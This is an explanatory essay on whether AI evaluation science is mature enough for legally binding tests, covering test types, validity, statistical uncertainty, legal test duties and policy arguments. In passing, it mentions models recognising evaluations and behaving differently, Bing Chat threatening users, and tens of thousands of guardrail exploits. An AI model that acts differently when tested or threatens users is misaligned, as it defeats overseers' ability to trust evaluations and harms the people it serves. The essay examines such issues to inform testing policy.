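# Whether AI evaluation science is mature enough to support legally binding tests

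## What an AI evaluation is and what a law can ask of it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or whether people can stop it from doing something. Developers evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before and after release, and governments have begun to write such tests into law. A law may only require a developer to tell the public about its testing, or it may keep a model off the market until the model passes. Either way, flaws in the test weaken the law. The law will not address a danger that the test misses, and if the same model can pass one day and fail another, its legal status can change just as easily. Whether the science is mature enough for binding tests therefore depends on what the tests measure and on the legal consequences of the results.

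### Three things a test can be about

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying to a seller to get a lower price when it buys supplies for a company. A safeguard evaluation tests the protections around the model, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that catch dangerous answers. Testers attack those protections and record what gets through. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network that links the testing efforts of nine countries and the European Union, makes the same distinctions. It also lists the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. This is a capability evaluation in a broad sense, since it measures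 what the model can do for somebody.

A law has to specify which of these it requires, because the same model can get a different result on each. A model may be able to attack a computer network, decline nearly every request to do so, and still comply when a user rewords the request. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone can use to run and alter it), the refusals offer little protection because users can remove them, so the capability result matters most. If the developer offers the model only through its own website, the safeguard result matters at least as much.

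In all three kinds of test, getting a model to do something dangerous shows that it can, but failing to do so shows only that the testers could not manage it with the methods, time and money they had. This matters to anyone drafting a statute, because a pass is usually a result of the second kind. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do. One competition it cites found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production.

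### From a feared harm to a legal consequence

Suppose a legislature fears that a new model will let people with no hacking skill carry out cyberattacks. This example and all its numbers are invented. Getting from the fear to a legal consequence takes seven steps, and somebody has to make a choice at each one.

A legislature first has to choose which harm a test should address, such as an untrained person using an AI model to break into a small hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. Experts can help through threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a system and how. But the choice is a judgement about what matters, and the legislature can't learn from test scores that it chose the wrong harm.

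Next the testers must name the ability that would cause this harm. NAAIMES calls it the measurement construct and advises evaluators to define it before they run any tests. It could be the model's own skill at breaking into networks, or how much the model improves a novice's ability to do so. These can differ, because a model that hacks very well may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for, while a mediocre hacker may still teach well. They coincide if the model can run the whole attack by itself, since the novice then only has to ask. The legislature worried about novices, so the right construct is how much the model helps them, not its own hacking skill.

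The testers next choose tasks to stand for the ability. They can't let volunteers attack a real hospital, so they build a mock network with a planted file in it. They recruit 80 people with no background in security and give them two days to reach the file. Forty get the model and an internet connection, and forty get only the internet. The mock network leaves out parts of a real attack, such as a security team that notices the intruder and the need to collect a ransom without getting caught. A cheaper design would replace the volunteers with automatically graded security puzzles for the model to solve. NAAIMES warns that the wish to automate pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can score, which may be poor measures of what they wanted to know.

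Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion that people draw from it, and it depends mostly on these first three steps. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. For a law about novices, the puzzles have less construct validity than the mock network. A test has external validity if its results hold outside the test, in this case on networks that someone is defending. It has internal validity if its set-up lets the testers identify what caused the result. If the volunteers with the model also had faster computers, the testers could not tell which of the two had helped.

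The fourth step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The released model may refuse the volunteers' requests, and the test would then measure its refusals rather than its full ability. If the law is about what a determined misuser could obtain, the testers need a version with the refusals switched off, volunteers coached in how to prompt it, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. According to NAAIMES, weak elicitation underestimates the model, while elicitation tuned too closely to one set of tasks yields a figure that holds only for those tasks.

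After that the testers can compute a score. Fourteen of the forty volunteers with the model reach the file, against six of the forty without it. That makes 35% against 15%, a gain of 20 percentage points. With groups this small the gain is uncertain, and the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{40} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{40}} \approx 0.094.$$

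The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 1.5 to 38.5 points. The model may have made almost no difference or more than tripled a novice's chance of success.

Reproducibility is the degree to which the same test gives the same result when it is run again or by someone else. If the model's true gain were exactly 20 points, about one repeat in four would show a gain below 15 just by chance, because of which volunteers took part. To shrink the margin to 5 points either way, the testers would need roughly 550 people in each group. Results could also differ because a second team would coach its volunteers and configure the model differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's version, settings, tools and text budget among the things an evaluator should specify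 when identifying what was tested. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that even small differences in prompt format can shift measured performance a good deal. When a statute refers to "the model's score", it therefore means the score of a model in a particular set-up.

The sixth item is the threshold, the level of a measured quantity at which a duty or restriction begins. The legislature has set it at 15 points. Justifying that number would mean returning to the hospital example and asking how many more attacks a gain of 15 points would produce, how much damage they would do, how much of it the public will accept, and what people would lose if the model stayed off the market. The study answers none of these questions. El Filali and Bedar separate risk assessment, which sets out the possible harms and what is acceptable, from evaluation, which finds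 out how often failures occur and under what conditions. Setting a threshold is part of risk assessment, even though its units come from evaluation, so a valid and perfectly repeatable test could still have an arbitrary threshold.

Laws on frontier models often contain a second threshold, which is easy to confuse with the pass mark. Several regimes use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which developers have any duties, including the duty to test. This threshold does not determine what happens after a bad result.

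The last step is the duty that the result triggers. The model scored 20 and the line is at 15, so the statute attaches a consequence, which might be a notice to the regulator, stronger safeguards or a ban on release. AI companies already make "if-then commitments" of this kind in their own safety policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science advised by a panel of experts from over 30 countries and international bodies, describes these commitments. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that it summarises, if a model reaches the "critical" tier, further development halts until specified safeguards are in place. These company policies are voluntary, but if a law set the consequence, a court or regulator could enforce it.

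### The evaluation gap

The weakest step in this chain is the one from test scores to real-world effects. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In the example, the gap is between 20 points on a mock network and any change in the number of hospitals that novices attack.

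AI evaluations have several limitations. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Good performance in controlled conditions often doesn't carry over to real use, where people make different requests and word them differently. Testers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so some failures will come from uses they never considered. Models can also increasingly tell tests from ordinary use, which this report calls evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when tested.

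Test results can overstate or understate how a model would perform in practice. Bengio and colleagues write that laboratory results often overstate a model's practical value. Tests of danger may overstate the threat because a mock network has no defenders, or understate it because the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or the model recognised the test. Understatement is the greater concern for a law against catastrophic misuse, but a developer whose model wrongly fails because a test overstated the threat has good reason to sue.

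A puzzle test could give the same score every time, in every laboratory, and still be a bad guide to what novices will do. Even a test that predicted this well would not settle whether the law should require it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary published on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that even with mature evaluations, some countries might make them compulsory and others might leave them voluntary.

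### Four kinds of test duty

A test duty is any legal obligation to run, report or undergo an evaluation. There are four main kinds, and the result has greater consequences in each than in the one before.

1. *A duty to publish.* The developer must disclose which tests it ran and what it found. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, works largely this way, and Bengio and colleagues cite it among the laws that compel developers to share information about risks. A developer with an alarming result complies by reporting it.

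2. *A duty to use a recognised method.* Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer still runs the test, but it can no longer choose any test it likes.

3. *A duty to submit to an outside evaluator.* Under Article 92 of the same Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for instance when the developer's own information is not enough to judge whether it has complied.

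4. *A release gate.* The developer may not release the model until the result, or the reviewer, allows it. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have this effect in practice: a public chatbot that could sway opinion needs a security assessment and a filing, and it does not open to the public until the regulator has registered it. The assessment there concerns mainly what the chatbot writes, political content included, and has little to do with skills such as hacking.

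In practice, these categories overlap. The US government tests frontier models from outside, but by agreement with developers. The OECD commentary lists voluntary arrangements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a further voluntary framework. The US government sets stricter requirements for itself than for developers. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a White House memorandum that requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deploying it, and to have an independent reviewer look for gaps in the accompanying impact assessment. The reviewer works inside the agency, so the review is independent of the project team but not of the agency.

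### How good the test has to be

If a law required developers to publish their test results, the study with 80 volunteers would work quite well. A reader who sees the 20 points, the interval and a description of the set-up can decide how much weight to give the result, and a researcher who thinks the mock network is unrealistic can object in public. The developer would meet its duty by reporting the result, even if the result was wrong. The test does have to be documented, because readers who see the 20 points without the interval will take a rough estimate for a firm one. If every developer picks its own test, nobody can compare their results.

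A duty to use a recognised method is harder to support, because somebody must be able to write the method down so that others can follow it. This work is under way for part of the field. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, published a first draft of practices for automated benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guide, published in July, also covers automated evaluations. It leaves out the interpretation of results, as well as uplift studies, propensity tests, safeguard tests and tests of AI agents, though it refers readers to other guidance for some of these tests and studies. Governments therefore have the most settled joint guidance for the security puzzles, which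 provide the least evidence about novices and hospitals, and much less for the study that the invented law needs.

A method duty can still be useful. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with the problem by requiring model evaluations to demonstrate certain properties, which NAAIMES lists as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could try to demonstrate these for an uplift study as well as for a set of puzzles. El Filali and Bedar are less satisfied with this style of regulation. They argue that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation without settling what it technically means, which leaves developers to define it.

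A test run by outside evaluators needs no pass mark, because they can explain in words why a score of 20 does or doesn't worry them. Their expert judgement can also make up for some of the test's crudeness. But the test must work for people who did not build the model, so they need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a working harness, and enough computing time and calendar time. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers with limited access often miss flaws, and that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

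A release gate needs a test that measures the right thing, a result that holds on repetition, a threshold that somebody can defend, and a rule for doubtful cases. With a small study, nearly every case is doubtful. Suppose the law forbids release until the developer has ruled out a gain of 15 points, and the model is useless to novices, so that six of the forty people in each group reach the file. The confidence interval then runs from about −16 to +16 points. The study has not ruled out a gain of 15, so the law blocks a model that made no difference. Suppose instead that the regulator may block a model only after showing a gain above 15. If six people succeed without the model, twenty of the forty who have it must succeed, a measured gain of 35 points, before the whole interval lies above 15. A model with a true gain of 20, which is over the legal limit, would be released more than nine times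 in ten.

Both rules use the same study and the same pass mark. A bigger study would bring them closer together, but it would require several hundred more volunteers for each model and each harm, and it would not address the missing defenders.

A crude test can still be enough to justify holding a model back. If 32 of the 40 volunteers with the model had reached the file, the interval would have started at about 48 points, far above any line the legislature was likely to draw, and better elicitation could only have raised the figure. Doubts about the mock network would remain, but a regulator would have solid grounds to block the model while somebody looked into them. A score of zero from the same 80 people would give far weaker grounds for releasing it.

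## The case for settling the measurement before making tests binding

People who want the law to wait argue that it is hard to justify clearing a model because it scored low, or blocking one that scored near the threshold. Most of them favour testing, but they don't want a score to have legal consequences until somebody has shown how far it can be trusted.

In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

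1. A test that decides whether a company may release a product needs a demonstrated link between the score and the harm.
2. AI evaluations don't yet have that link.
3. A rule written today would therefore fix a poor measure in law, where it would be hard to change.
4. The rule would bring lawsuits, paperwork, models tuned to the test, and a public that mistakes a pass for proof of safety.
5. Developers and governments can meanwhile test models by agreement and improve the science without those costs.

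If all five claims are true, legislators should wait. But few people accept all five, and some of the writers who argue hardest that the tests are weak deny that voluntary testing is enough.

### What a score has to predict

A regulator can test only a small sample of what a product will do. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 position paper by Stanovsky, Keydar and other computer scientists and lawyers, argues that the regulator therefore needs a theory of how the sample relates to the rest of the product's behavior. Car safety has such a theory. American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), and Newton's second law, $F = m \times a$, lets them extend the results to other speeds. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h. Drug trials rely on theory too. If pharmacologists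 have reason to think the right dose depends on body weight, they know to recruit patients of different weights, and they can apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

Stanovsky and colleagues say that deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers to exploit any pattern that helps the model predict text, and nobody can say which features of a request produced the answer. They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. The regulator writes a list of test requests, and by accident every dangerous one contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" gets a perfect score, but it will tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using that word. A longer list makes this accident less likely, but the regulator can't balance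 the list against features she doesn't know about.

Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests twenty such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Stanovsky and colleagues cite this multiple comparisons problem as a reason to distrust even benchmarks drawn from realistic use, since developers keep modifying their models until they pass.

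The argument is strong against a rule that releases a model because it passed a test, but much weaker against a rule that holds a model back because testers watched it break into a network. Testers can observe the break-in without a theory of why it happened.

The demand for a causal theory may also be too strict. If testers could draw a random sample of the requests that users will send, they could estimate how often the model fails without knowing how it works. But they can't draw that sample before release, and attackers pick the requests most likely to succeed. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators approve drugs with side effects that nobody can explain, and that governments write rules for earthquakes under great uncertainty. They ask only that a rule rest on the best causal theory available, and they believe there is none for deep learning.

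### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing for frontier models often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out what the comparison assumes. They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a regulator can block a product's release, based on tests the firm must run. The testing and the veto support each other. A drug company follows the FDA's rules on trials because it needs the results for approval, and because it will submit another drug in a few years.

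Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that made this work for medicines and compare them with AI as it stood in 2024.

| What approval depends on | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite thing to approve | A registered molecule | Further training or new tools can change the risk, and it is unclear when a changed model counts as a new one |
| Firms that the regulator knows | A manageable number, with staff who deal with the regulator | A few leading developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
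| Measurable risks | Known side effects, common enough for statistics | Harms with no agreed probability, and harms nobody has imagined |
| Tests that the regulator can see | Companies register drugs under study, and outside scientists help design the trials | Developers share information unevenly and may not document internal tests |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers and licensed prescribers keep most of them out of the market | Large training runs are detectable in data centres, but developers can move abroad |

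Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these gaps the most serious: the difficulty of enforcing test requirements and release restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Liver damage is an established indicator in drug testing. Doctors know that drugs can cause it and what it leads to, and they can detect it and use statistics to estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial regulators' stress tests. The tests run before the 2008 crisis missed the danger because their designers had not imagined a severe enough fall in house prices.

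Enforcement is hard even for regulators with far more staff and experience. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26, according to a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove that licensing AI can't work. Drug regulation developed slowly. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block new ones before release. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Both steps drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics and responded to particular crises. Supporters of delay can cite this history as evidence that the power to block releases should wait for the science. But the 1906 law was binding long before the science was mature, so the history is better evidence for delaying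 that power than for delaying all binding law.

### Writing a weak measure into law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society in early 2024. The institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) ranks three ways a government could use evaluations, from most to least workable at present: exploring risks in general, investigating a particular model or company, and requiring a pass before release. The last is the least workable because most of the problems with evaluations grow as a test goes from being one source of information to being a condition of release.

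Public benchmarks quickly become obsolete as developers make progress, so a statute that names a test may soon require a useless one. Health regulators keep such details in guidance, which they can update easily. A legislature can likewise make testing compulsory and leave the choice of test to somebody else, which weakens the premise that a rule written now would lock in a bad measure. The premise still applies to a statute that specifies a particular test and pass mark.

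Attaching legal consequences to failure creates other problems. Interviewees expected companies to train models to pass any legally required test. They worried that harmful models would slip through, that a faulty test would block acceptable ones, and that small developers would face high costs. They also doubted that evaluation results would meet the standard for legal evidence, although they thought a bad result could justify a closer investigation. A company that lost a release date over such a result would have obvious grounds to sue.

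These views come from a small group in 2024, and both the tests and the models have changed since then. In May 2026, the institute still reported limited evidence that current methods of checking AI systems work, according to Think Digital Partners (2026), though that report concerned the British public sector rather than frontier models.

In a June 2026 article in The American Bazaar, Potarazu's main worry is that the new federal testing plan will give false assurance. He doubts that officials can learn much about a frontier model in 30 days, since many of its worst weaknesses appear only after thousands or millions of people have used it. His larger doubt is whether governments have the expertise to understand what they are testing. Without it, he thinks, the review will look like oversight while most of the work remains undone. He still calls voluntary evaluation a reasonable aim.

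The Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion is narrower than opponents of regulation might like. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, associate director Andrew Strait warned policymakers against basing policy decisions on safety tests "alone". He wanted comprehensive legislation and strong enforcement alongside them.

### The voluntary route

The United States is the easiest place to examine the premise that testing can improve without a mandate, because its federal government has chosen that route. CAISI's first agreements with developers date from 2024, and three more companies signed in May 2026. Under the newer agreements, developers supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. This gives government testers part of what they need for good elicitation.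 An interagency group runs the tests, which focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that added a second channel. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or government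 clearance before release.

The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The text counts the period from the model's release to other trusted partners, which can come much earlier than public release, although summaries such as the law firm King & Spalding's often describe it as 30 days before public release. Anthropic, for example, had at that point given its Mythos model only to a limited group that included technology companies and banks (Fortune, 2026). With a staged release like that, the government could finish its review long before the public got the model.

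The White House did not publish the framework. Goryachev (2026) writes in a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that officials went through the finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. In an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) cites an Axios report that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. Londoño accepts that some details of a cyber test could help attackers, but sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the President to release the framework.

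This secrecy makes it harder for voluntary testing to settle the measurement. Government testers may learn a great deal from early access, but outside researchers can't repeat tests they haven't seen or check whether the threshold makes sense. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests keeping some test details confidential so that companies can't train for them, but it also warns that secrecy makes the testers harder to hold to account. A government can publish its method while keeping the questions secret.

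The route may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the Mythos preview to about 70 more organisations, and Londoño notes that the administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A developer that declines to join the framework has to consider what else the government might do.

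On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The companies commit to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole process. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no legal duty.

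The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until they set those standards, six auditors could use six methods. The outside auditors are also meant to check whether a company's controls work as intended. That is useful, but a company can have excellent monitoring and still use a poor test of whether its model helps novices attack hospitals.

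The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in a 2024 report that voluntary agreements can't replace a legal right of access for testers. The report cites press accounts that the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, had struggled to get access to models before release. On this view, the law should guarantee testers access early and set a pass mark later, if at all.

### What would count as ready

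People who want to wait should say what they are waiting for. Stanovsky and colleagues set the highest bar, an explanation of a model's behaviour good enough for tested cases to support conclusions about untested ones. Interpretability research, which tries to find out why a model produces its answers, is nowhere near that. They point out that even proving that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Waiting for that standard could mean waiting indefinitely. In the meantime, they would regulate AI without relying on test scores, by requiring warning labels on lower-risk products and a human to oversee and answer for every use in high-risk settings such as medical devices.

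Carpenter and Ezell's conditions seem more attainable. They include agreed indicators of catastrophic risk, a common framework for combining results from different models, and enough access for regulators to see what developers are building and testing. Regulators already use imperfect measures in medicine. The FDA approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcomes people care about, such as tumour growth in place of death from cancer. A cyber benchmark could be used similarly if researchers showed that models with higher scores were later involved in more or worse attacks. That would take several years of incident reports covering many models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest such reporting as a way to learn, but warn that it took decades to develop in medicine.

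Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and other AI researchers made a related proposal in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They want a blueprint, drawn up in advance, that sets out how policy should respond to conditions such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm. For now, they prioritize research on the risks and more openness from developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute is confident that investment will solve many of the problems with evaluations. Its interviewees pointed to cars, aviation and medicines, where regulators built up evidence over time on how test results translate into real harm.

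All of this assumes that society can recover from its mistakes and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this may not hold for the worst risks, because a severe enough disaster could create conditions "from which it is hard to escape". They accept that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Supporters of binding tests build on this point by replying that choosing to delay has its own risks.

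### Delay, or no mandate at all

Some critics of binding tests would support them if the measurement improved, while others would still object. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would support a binding test that was valid and repeatable and had a well-founded pass mark.

Better measurement would probably change the Ada Lovelace Institute's position on binding tests. The institute had argued in an earlier report for an approval gate modelled on the FDA's, and in 2024 it still wanted regulators to have the power to block models that appear unsafe. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval should be the goal, but their objections are about how well approval regulation fits AI, and that fit can improve. Stanovsky and colleagues would accept a test only after a scientific breakthrough that they don't expect soon.

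*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in The Batch, gives different reasons. It welcomes the idea of a standard set of tests but says the market should produce it. It argues that compulsory tests before release would slow American developers against foreign rivals, and could let big companies use regulation to shut out open-source competitors. A more accurate test would not answer either objection. The White House made a similar argument in a social media post that King & Spalding quotes, denying that it was overseeing AI models and saying that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

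Londoño warns that a secret process could become as restrictive as a licence, yet he would like Congress to write a testing framework into law, partly because a statute would outlast changes of administration. The administration has also left open the possibility of binding rules. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

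## The case for making tests binding now

Supporters of binding tests accept much of the criticism of today's tests, but they don't think governments should wait for better ones. They think the tests stay weak partly because nobody has to buy better ones, and partly because the companies with the best evidence decide how much of it to share. They expect neither to change while governments wait.

### Why developers may buy too little testing

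A thorough test can cost a developer far more than the expense of running it. If the test finds a danger that a cheaper one would have missed, the developer may have to hold back a product while competitors sell theirs. But most of the harm that the test prevents would have fallen on other people.

Some made-up numbers show how this can tilt the decision. Suppose a better test costs an extra $c$ = 2 million dollars and has a 5% chance, $p$, of finding a danger that the ordinary test misses. Fixing the problem would delay the release, at a loss to the developer of $L$ = 150 million dollars. It would also prevent harm of $H$ = 1 billion dollars, of which the developer would otherwise have paid a share $s$ = 10% through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer comes out ahead only if

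$$p\,s\,H > c + p\,L.$$

For the developer, the left side is 5 million dollars and the right side is 9.5 million, so it keeps using the ordinary test. Society bears the whole harm, so for society the left side is $pH$, or 50 million dollars, and the better test is well worth buying.

Liability could also close this gap. If courts made the developer pay more than 19% of the harm, it would buy the better test without a mandate. But liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

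It is harder to establish whether real developers behave this way. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about AI accountability in 2023. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites one commenter who thought the market would probably reward lax audits, if it had any effect at all. Another saw few reasons for a company to commission an outside audit unless the law or its clients required one. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for issues such as testing before release. None of these comments measures what companies spend on tests or what the tests leave out.

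### How a duty could create demand

NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems. It argued that this would provide a check on false claims and risky products and give people a reason to build stronger evaluation systems. NTIA mentions the second effect only briefly, but it is easy to see how it would happen. Once developers must hire evaluators, evaluators have a dependable income and can recruit staff. Regulators who receive reports from several evaluators will want to compare them, which creates pressure for standard methods. If the law makes evaluators share their data, researchers can also use the data from repeated tests to find out which ones predict anything.

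Several commenters told NTIA that auditors had no mature standards to work from, and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. NTIA conceded both the lack of standards and the burden on small firms, and suggested ways to reduce the cost. A central board could write audit standards so that each industry didn't have to write its own. Auditors could query a company's data without receiving all of it, and could build on checks the company already runs. NTIA also wanted public spending on test datasets, computing power, independent testers and staff training, which would help the supply of audits meet the demand created by a mandate.

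Alan Davidson, then head of the agency, compared the proposed audits to the financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). But financial auditors check accounts against widely accepted accounting principles, and AI auditors have no equivalent. The comparison therefore supports the demand argument only if compulsory audits helped to produce those principles.

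In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that the United States should want its businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, not divert the money to auditors and lawyers. She accepts that a mandate would create paid work for auditors, but doubts that the work would be worth paying for and thinks voluntary frameworks adapt faster.

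Frontier models pose a further difficulty because the market for evaluating them would be tiny. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Five customers can't support many competing evaluators, and each evaluator would know that an unwelcome report could lose it a fifth of the market. Khan suggests the government could do the testing itself, which might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

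Anthropic's policy proposals take the market route, with measures meant to correct for this. Anthropic (2026) concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist", yet it would require each large developer to start engaging at least one within six months of the law's enactment. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was evaluating.

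### Who holds the evidence

A legislature that waits for proof before acting depends on whoever can produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. They also argue, for six reasons, that the existing evidence gives a skewed picture of the risks, though they don't object to basing policy on evidence.

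- Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler associations survive the training that removes them.
- A clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.
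- AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, so they may overlook harms to other people.
- The field prizes performance. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they appealed to it far more often than to users' rights or ethical principles.
- Industry pays for much of the research. One study found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

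Casper and colleagues recall how other industries used calls for more research to oppose government action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and in 1990 a physicist used similar words against action on climate change. They see a possible parallel in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a proposal by Bommasani and others, because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose.

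The history is a fair warning about motives but a weaker argument about AI. The alarms about tobacco and climate change proved right, and a list of false alarms would support the opposite lesson. Undisclosed ties are a reason to read an article more carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The argument about incentives to keep records is stronger, since it doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Companies have lost cases after communicating risks internally, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford*. A careful company therefore has a reason not to write dangers down unless the law requires it. If the law does, outsiders can compare companies' records and ask any company that took fewer precautions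 than its competitors to explain why.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. It is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

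They propose fifteen measures, none of which assumes that any particular risk is real:

- Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register their frontier models.
- Developers would document each model's basic features and intended uses, assess its risks themselves, and have an independent third party assess them too.
- Developers would also report on their plans to reduce risks, their monitoring after release, their security, their use of computing power and their shutdown procedures.
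- Regulators would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers.
- Labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports complete the list.

In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, none fully required independent assessment. China, the EU and South Korea required it in part, and Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US did not.

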